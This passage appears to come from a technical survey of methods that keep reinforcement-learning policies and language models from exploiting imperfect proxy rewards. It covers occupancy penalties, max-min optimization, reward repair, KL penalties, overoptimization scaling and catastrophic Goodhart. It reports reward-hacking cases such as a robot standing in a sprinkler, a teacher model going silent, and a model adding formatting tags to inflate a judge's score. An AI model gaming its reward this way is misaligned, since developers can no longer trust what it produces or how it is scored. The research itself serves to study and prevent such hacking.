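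In the glucose example, the earlier table of occupancy measures gives a χ² of about 0.42. The share of time in range rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the standard deviation is 0.5, so g is 0.5. If r were 0.8, the bound would guarantee a true gain of 0.14 standard deviations. With a cost of 6 per raise, r is only 0.56, so the bound allows a loss of 0.060. The actual loss is 0.056.

A weaker correlation doesn't improve the bound, despite the factor 1/r, because g can never exceed √χ². The bound is therefore at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², or about 0.63√χ² for r = 0.9 and 0.27√χ² for r = 0.5.

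The baseline has a bound of 0, so a program that maximizes the bound exactly using the correct r never outputs a policy with a lower true return than the baseline's.

### Why close action probabilities are not enough

PPO and TRPO limit how far action probabilities move, and developers of language models usually penalize the same kind of distance. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can give a similar guarantee. For any standard divergence, and however steeply the penalty increases with it, there is a decision problem with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy does better than the baseline on the penalized objective but has a lower true return.

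The proof uses a state that a policy can leave for good. Suppose γ is 0.99 and that each hour the baseline moves a patient permanently from state A to state B with probability 0.01, while the new policy does so with probability 0.02. The proxy is −1 in A and 1 in B, and the true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. The proxy and true reward agree in two other states, which the policy can't affect, and this brings the overall correlation to r.

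In state A, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is about 0.004. But of the time each policy spends in A and B, the baseline spends half in B and the new policy spends about two thirds. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the KL divergence is a tenth as large, but the shift in time is almost the same. For any strength of the action penalty, some γ makes the penalty smaller than the gain in proxy reward.

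The occupancy measure reflects the shift. For r = 0.5 and γ near 1, g is about 0.083 and √((1 − r²)χ²) is about 0.144, so the bound is negative and a program that uses it would keep the baseline. TRPO's bound accounts for the same compounding through the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

The same thing happened in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the baseline had action probabilities close to the baseline's, but it left typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

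### Occupancy-regularized policy optimization

The bound suggests maximizing

(average proxy reward) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

where σ_proxy is the proxy's standard deviation under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm for this is occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). In each round, the program runs both the new policy and the baseline and trains a network, called a discriminator, to tell their state-action pairs apart. The network's output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio. The program subtracts a multiple of the estimated ratio from each reward and updates the policy with PPO. Because it has to run the new policy many times during training, the method suits a simulator better than a hospital ward.

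They compared χ² with KL because KL penalizes extreme departures less. A state-action pair that becomes 100 times as likely counts as 99 in the average that defines χ², but only as 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, in the average that defines KL.

The experiments covered traffic, diabetes, a simulated pandemic, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and diabetes in thousands. "Best" means the penalty strength with the highest true reward, and the last column uses λ = σ_proxy.

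| Environment | Baseline | No penalty | Action χ², best | Occupancy χ², best | Occupancy χ², λ = σ_proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −1.85 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −113.3 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −12.20 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 7.99 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did far worse than the baseline in all four environments. At the best penalty strength, the occupancy penalty beat the baseline in all four, while the action penalty beat it in two.

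But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength by looking at the true reward, which a hospital with only a proxy can't do. The choice had a large effect on the results. In traffic, the best λ was 0.00004. At half that strength, the five runs had a median of −1.35 but a standard deviation of 30, and at a quarter of it the median was −54.

Setting λ to σ_proxy doesn't require the true reward, and the theory shows it is cautious enough for any positive r because √(1 − r²) is never above 1. With this λ, the method beat the baseline in traffic and on the grid, about matched it in the pandemic and did much worse in diabetes. The theorem rules out such a loss if every calculation is exact, so approximations in training probably caused it. In traffic, diabetes and the grid, the best λ was a fifth of σ_proxy, which the theory justifies only if r is about 0.98.

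### The worst reward with a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies maximin directly to the unknown reward. The uncertainty set contains every reward function that, under the baseline, has a fixed average and standard deviation and a correlation of r with the proxy. The method looks for the policy with the highest worst-case average reward over this set.

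Plain maximin can lead to paralysis, but here the baseline has the same average reward under every reward function in the set. Maximin is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case improvement over the baseline, as in Petrik and colleagues' special case where the hospital knows how patients respond to the baseline's actions.

The worst case has a closed form. In standard deviations of the true reward, the lowest possible gain is

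r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This follows from splitting the standardized true reward into r times the standardized proxy and √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Moving to the new policy changes the mean of the proxy part by r × g. The density ratio has variance χ² under the baseline, and the proxy accounts for g² of it. The remainder lowers the true reward most when it is perfectly negatively correlated with the rest of the density ratio, which has variance χ² − g². This worst case gives the subtracted term.

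In the glucose example, the most damaging remainder penalizes raising the dose. For r = 0.56, the worst reward in the set is, up to scale, the one with a penalty of 6 for each dose increase. For r = 0.8, Liu's guaranteed gain is 0.155 standard deviations, compared with 0.141 from Laidlaw's bound. Liu's value is never lower than Laidlaw's because it is the exact worst case.

A correlation measured under the baseline gives no information about states and actions that the baseline never reaches. The worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low, so the exact maximin policy never visits them. This blocks hacking that relies on a trick nobody has used before, but it also rules out every new treatment. In practice, programs don't follow the rule perfectly. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still visited some state-action pairs outside the baseline's range, because its discriminator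 had too little training to detect them. After they trained the discriminator for longer, their traffic policy visited no such pairs that the discriminator could detect.

### How much correlation a change needs

Both bounds are above zero under the same condition. In Laidlaw's, g must exceed √((1 − r²)χ²). In Liu's, r × g must exceed √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²), and squaring both sides and rearranging gives the same result:

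g² > (1 − r²)χ², with g above 0

The ratio g²/χ² is the squared correlation between the density ratio and the proxy under the baseline. A change qualifies only if g²/χ² + r² > 1.

Suppose the proxy scores of the available options are normally distributed under the baseline, and a hospital chooses only among the top-scoring fraction q, as a quantilizer does. Then χ² is 1/q − 1, and g is the average standardized score of that fraction.

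| Options kept | g | χ² | r must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 999 | 0.994 |

Stronger selection raises g slowly and χ² quickly, so the required correlation soon approaches 1. The reward model with an error of 1 percent, whose r is at least 0.99, would be good enough for choosing from the top 1 percent but might not be good enough for the top 0.1 percent.

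Whether a change qualifies depends on its shape as well as its size. Suppose the hospital instead makes each option 1 + 0.3z times as likely as before, where z is its standardized proxy score. This is possible if no score is more than about 3.3 standard deviations below average. The density ratio is linear in the proxy, so g²/χ² is 1 and the change qualifies for any positive r. The true gain is exactly 0.3r standard deviations. A weak proxy can therefore justify a gentle shift toward higher scores but not a strict cutoff.

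However, a policy can usually reweight only its actions, not the states patients arrive in. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is a problem in which some policy improves on the baseline under both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. One of their examples, with r = 0.5, fits a hospital with two types of patient. The dose matters for two thirds of patients, and the baseline splits them equally between two doses. One dose has a true reward and a proxy of 1, and the other has a true reward of −1 and a proxy of 0. The remaining third of patients have a true reward of 0 and a proxy of −1 whatever the staff do.

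Giving every patient the better dose raises the average true reward by 0.67. But g² is 0.17 and χ² is 0.67, so the hospital would need r above 0.87 to justify the switch. A partial switch wouldn't help, because it reduces g² and χ² in the same proportion. Much of the disagreement between the two rewards comes from patients whom no dose affects. Among the others, the proxy ranks the two doses correctly, so the hospital could justify the switch if it measured the correlation separately within each type of patient.

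### Results of the max-min method

Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same environments, with newly trained baselines. The table gives the true reward and the worst-case score for the r used in training. Diabetes rewards are in thousands. The baseline's worst-case score is 0 by construction.

| Environment | Baseline, true | ORPO, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
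|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policies earned a higher true reward than the baseline in all four environments, and their worst-case scores were much better than ORPO's in the first three. In traffic and on the grid, protecting against the worst reward meant a lower true reward than ORPO's.

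However, every worst-case score is negative, so by the method's criterion the hospital should have rejected all of these policies and kept the baseline. The policies did improve the true reward, but the improvements come from the particular true rewards in the simulators, and the guarantee does not explain them.

Some worst-case rewards are also implausible, since the set includes every function with the right correlation. A second version of the method considers only weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights, like the rewards in Syed and Schapire's work. The worst-case weights then show which features a policy is most likely to be exploiting. Against rewards built from the proxy's own features, this version had a worst-case score of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, so it beat the baseline under all of them. Against rewards built from the true reward's features, such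 as commute time and political cost, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee failed when the list left out a feature that mattered.

### Choosing r

The hospital has to supply r, and the results depend heavily on it. Liu and colleagues trained a policy at each of nine values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and picked the policy with the best worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

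| Environment | r chosen | Values of r that beat the baseline's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Tomato grid | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The policy with the chosen value of r beat the baseline each time, but only 13 of the 36 policies overall did. The selection rule also has a weakness. The worst-case scores for different values of r are taken over different sets of rewards, so a policy that improves on the proxy automatically scores better when a higher r is assumed.

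Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at small r to excessive caution, but trouble with optimization or with estimating density ratios seems a likelier explanation. A cautious policy under this objective stays close to the baseline, so it should score about as well as the baseline. In diabetes at r = 0.1, however, the policy scored −169, compared with the baseline's −80. The two papers also report conflicting results for ORPO on the tomato grid. Liu and colleagues' runs with λ between 0.021 and 0.05 all scored below 1, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues report 8.61 and 7.99 for λ at 0.025 and 0.05.

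A hospital that can measure the true reward for some past decisions could estimate r from them. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval computed with Fisher's transformation, a standard formula for correlations. If 100 records show a correlation of 0.85, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit is about 0.80, slightly too low for choosing from the top 10 percent of a bell curve. With 1,000 records, the limit is about 0.83, which is high enough.

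The estimate of r is least reliable when the proxy leaves out a rare disaster. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that one decision in 10,000 causes a harm of 200 standard deviations of the proxy. The true correlation is about 0.45, because the rare harm accounts for most of the variance in the true reward. But a sample of 1,000 records has a 90 percent chance of including no such harm, and the hospital would then estimate r at 1.

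Liu and colleagues also propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all plausible values of r, but they have not tested this.

### When the baseline is poor

Both methods keep the new policy near the baseline, so a poor baseline limits what they can achieve. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, the baseline scored −12.26 and a policy trained on the true reward scored −2.65. The best penalized policy scored −10.24, achieving about a fifth of the possible gain. In the traffic and diabetes tasks, where the gap between the baseline and the true-reward policy was smaller, penalized policies achieved roughly 85 percent of the possible gain.

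In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill argue that many tasks have no baseline good enough for this approach. They used weaker baselines in the same four environments, including an insulin policy that imitated a few expert demonstrations and a robot that watered only some of the tomatoes. None of the divergence penalties they tried worked well with these baselines.

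Their alternative, Preference-Based Reward Repair, uses the baseline only for comparison. It trains a policy on the proxy, shows people pairs of trajectories, one from that policy and one from the baseline, and asks which is better. It then learns a correction to add to the proxy and repeats. The training favors corrections that lower the reward for bad behavior and leaves the proxy unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. The policy can move as far from the baseline as maximizing the repaired reward requires.

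Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove an SPI-style guarantee for the true reward. Once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, its true return is at least the baseline's. By then, people have compared this policy with the baseline. If the baseline had been better, their answers would have changed the reward, and the policy would have changed with it. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes, judge each trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones, and compare every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people judge whole trajectories this way.

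In the experiments, a program simulated people's answers from the true reward, with some noise. The repaired rewards led to policies that beat the baseline in all four environments, and the method matched or outperformed its competitors even when the baseline was a randomly initialized policy. The results are averages of only three runs. A repaired reward is also still a proxy, and in the diabetes simulator, training on it for longer than the repair process had used eventually made the policy worse.

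## From 2022: keeping language models close to a reference policy

Language-model developers face the proxy problem whenever they train on human feedback, because a reward model learned from people's comparisons only approximates what people want. Their usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which serves as the baseline. The developer looks for the policy π that solves

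max over π of E_π[r̂] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r̂ is the reward model's score, π₀ is the starting model and β is the price of each unit of KL divergence, called a nat. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, restate the known solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives one response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 5 points above every other response. The trained model gives that response 1.2 percent of the time with β = 2, about 13 percent with β = 1, and about 96 percent with β = 0.5. If the high score is a mistake, a smaller β means users see the wrongly scored response more often.

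Like safe policy improvement (SPI), this recipe limits how far the new policy can move from a baseline. The penalty is zero at π₀, so the exact solution never has a lower proxy reward than the starting model. But the recipe provides no certificate for the true reward. It sets no allowed shortfall ζ or failure probability δ, and developers choose β by trial. Anyone who wants a certificate has to add a test after training, as Chittepu and colleagues do.

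### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away from its starting point. Because human comparisons were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

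The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as fitted coefficients, the curves were

- best-of-n: d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting model's score at d = a/b. Since KL is d², a model at four times the peak's KL is no better than the baseline. For reinforcement learning the factor is e², or about 7.4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

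Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

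### How much divergence the data support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and a budget of K nats. Then no policy can gain more than

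σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

over the starting model, whose choices don't depend on the rewards.

The two terms come from separate limits. A policy within K nats of such a starting model can gain at most σ√(2K). M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), allowing more divergence doesn't raise the largest possible gain.

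If p is 1, a budget of about 7 nats needs 600 comparisons and one of about 13 needs 300,000. Using 500 times as much data raises the largest possible gain only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Developers can't easily measure p, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. For example, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each number of comparisons M, up to 300,000, they found the best gold score that any n up to 8,192 reached. A straight line in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² between 0.951 and 0.992, compared with roughly 0.5 for a straight line in M. A straight line in log M fitted almost as well as one in √(log M), and the difference was not significant for the smallest proxy.

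The experiment did not directly test the advice about K. The theory also leaves out the harm from too much optimization. In its constructions, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so extra optimization neither helps nor hurts. With the trained reward models of Gao and colleagues, however, extra optimization lowered the gold score.

### When a few errors are enormous

The σ√(2K) limit depends on rewards rarely taking extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, policies within any KL budget above zero can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward. If the true reward has a light tail, its possible gain approaches zero as the KL divergence does, so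 almost all of the extra proxy reward is error.

Suppose the reward model's error is independent of a response's true value and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. A policy copies the starting model, except that it raises the probability of responses with an error above t from 1/t³ to 1/√t.

| t | Probability of such a response | Density ratio | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence in nats | Largest gain at that KL if errors were normal |
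|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10⁵ | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 150 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10¹⁵ | 1,500 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The last column uses normal errors with the same standard deviation. The true reward is the same in every row because the policy selects only on error. The policy in each row moves less probability than the one above and gains ten times as much, because the errors grow faster than the probability it gives them shrinks. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and the natural logarithm of 10¹⁵ is only about 35. A quantilizer's cap on the density ratio would rule these policies out, and so would a strict limit on χ², which rises from about 10⁴ to 10¹² down the table.

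If errors are normally distributed, giving a small probability to responses with error above t adds about t²/2 nats of divergence from the reference policy per unit of probability but raises the expected measured reward by only about t per unit, so favoring extreme responses is an inefficient use of the allowed divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit.

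Independence is essential here. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, but for the rest it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, but the highest scores go almost entirely to responses within one standard deviation of the average that have large errors, so strong selection yields a true reward of at most 1.

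To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. Scores were approximately normal for the chat model's responses and for the smaller model on random strings, but the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none that would raise the average score much while keeping the policy close to the reference. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

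This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings and the tests measured scores, not errors. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling curves of 2022. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models are related to true quality, so features that earn undeserved points also make responses worse.

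Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case but can create a new error. For example, a stock-trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses. Even with a heavy-tailed reward, the policies in the table are only one family of good solutions to the penalized objective, and training may not find them.

### When the reference is an imitator

The starting model is usually trained to predict text that people wrote, so it only approximates the human behavior that the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap undermines the penalty.

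Training the imitator makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, and the penalty makes KL(policy ‖ imitator) small, but together they don't limit KL(policy ‖ person). Suppose the person never takes some action, and the imitator and the new policy both take it 1 percent of the time. Then KL(person ‖ imitator) is about 0.01 and KL(policy ‖ imitator) is 0, but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Take a simple event that is missing from its training data, such as the first conversation of a new decade. For every program that imitates the person, a slightly longer one imitates the person until that event and maximizes the proxy reward afterward. Both fit the data equally well. If the second needs 30 more bits of code, the imitator must give such programs at least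 2⁻³⁰ of its total weight. An agent that switches to maximizing the proxy reward after the event therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 21 nats, however long it continues.

More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer but doesn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. By contrast, when Simão and colleagues estimated clinicians' behavior for SPIBB, the extra shortfall their guarantee allowed shrank as the number of records grew. That guarantee covers a problem with a fixed list of states, so no situation is new in this sense.

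In the experiment, the language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a copy of it trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The teacher received more reward when a second program judged the student's replies to be more positive. The researchers built the teacher's network so that its total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

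With 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. After both sides had been silent for a while, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence from it. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

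A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of the imitator but further than that from the people the imitator imitates. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent in a larger share of its turns, even though its divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence.

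These results support one part of the theory, that training can use a small budget to switch an imitator into a simple behavior that people rarely show. They don't show that the policies with the highest reward are simple in general, and the harm here was that the teacher was rude. The theorem also describes an imitator that no one can build.

The proposed alternative comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, first posted in 2021. Its imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

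If the set contains the truth, the imitator never overestimates the probability of any action, so a policy within a given number of nats of the imitator is also within that distance of the person. The user can choose the size of the set so that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The standard penalty lacks this kind of guarantee, which covers distance from the person but not reward. The imitator also asks for help less and less often over time.

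Nobody can yet compute this imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to rely on this when a catastrophe is possible. The need for human help is a drawback, and a policy kept this close to human behavior may also miss solutions that people would never think of.

### Choosing the limit with true rewards

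Developers who can measure the true reward for some responses don't have to guess how much optimization is safe. HedgeTune, the algorithm from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true reward scores to set the strength of best-of-n and similar methods. It relies on a proof that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger, so that reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

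Suppose the true reward equals a response's proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, except that responses in the top 5 percent are worthless. Best-of-n then has an expected true reward of

n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1)

which is 0.45 for n = 1, reaches its maximum of 0.62 at n = 4 and falls to 0.07 at n = 50. In this case HedgeTune would choose n = 4.

In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy wrong only for its top 5 percent. At the best softness setting, soft selection, in which the top score doesn't always win, gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning again avoided the decline in true reward, and when a proxy was always at odds with the true reward, the best setting was to keep the starting model. SPI would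 also require that fallback, but HedgeTune chooses by the estimated average and includes no margin for sampling error.

Wang and colleagues extend this idea by weighting the reference model as well as the reward model. They learn both weights, which can be negative, from 200 calibration questions with known answers. On multiple-choice science questions, they paired a reference model that was right 63.4 percent of the time with an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could set. When the proxy was right less than about 40 percent of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its best weight was negative, because its choice of an answer was then evidence that the answer was wrong. When they allowed only positive weights, accuracy fell back to that of the reference model as the proxy got worse.

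They also pooled four small language models to choose among up to 200 answers to school mathematics problems. Each row of the table gives the percentage of correct answers when a different model supplied the candidates.

| Model supplying the answers | One sample | Most accurate best-of-n rule | Calibrated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
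| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The pool gained most where the starting model was weak. A developer could add an SPI test by checking the pool on 200 further questions. With a one-sided 95 percent margin of about 6 points for Gemma and 4 for Phi, the test would confirm Gemma's gain of 19 points but probably not Phi's gain of less than 3. The method also needs a true reward that someone can check, which is easier for arithmetic than for helpfulness.

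### Replacing the penalty or moving the reference

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a limit that does not use a baseline. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot but the response's true quality very little. Their method penalizes the squared length of the training gradient, which steers the model toward flatter regions. The theory assumes continuous actions, whereas words are discrete.

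They compared this with other methods on general instructions, scored by how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response, and on school mathematics, scored by the percentage of correct answers. The mathematics task had two versions: during training, a rule checked the answers in one, and a small language model graded them in the other.

| Task and model size | Starting model | No restraint | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
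|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | – | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | – | 75.7 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | – | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | – | 67.8 |

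The last row shows the clearest failure relative to the baseline, with the larger model's accuracy falling from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without restraint. The researchers saw the smaller model add excessive brackets and new formatting tags that led the judge to score its answers too highly. With a reliable rule as the reward, the KL penalty did not help, and the smaller model scored 8 points lower with it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

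The gradient penalty did best in every row, but it offers even less of a guarantee than the KL penalty. It can steer a model toward a flat region where the proxy is wrong, and it doesn't limit the distance from the starting model. The researchers tuned each method's strength by grid search, and in the instruction experiments they used the judged win rate to decide when to stop, which requires some measure of true quality.

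Reference resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. One test on a summarization task measured the share of summaries that a gold model rated above the reference summaries. Resets raised this share from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for one with half a billion. For a stronger model with 1.5 billion parameters, resets made almost no difference, at 82.0 compared with 82.5 percent.

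Resets let the policy move further from the original reference. Each round multiplies the current probabilities by e^(r̂/β), so after i rounds of exact optimization the policy is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/i. In the example at the start of this section, a response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a score 5 points too high. Without resets, the penalty with β = 2 would hold its probability at 1.2 percent. With resets, the probability rises to 13 percent after two rounds, 64 percent after three and 96 percent after four. The fourth round moves the model only 0.29 nats from its latest reference but leaves it 6.4 nats from the original.

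Any method with a moving baseline is subject to this drift, but the experimental results were better than expected from the formula. Lowering β alone did not match the results of resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how training proceeded. Late in each round, after the reward had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the model's current responses, so the next round began with a better proxy. The experiments had a gold model that could check this accuracy. A developer without one can still keep the original model as a fixed comparison and test the final model against it, as Daedalus does.
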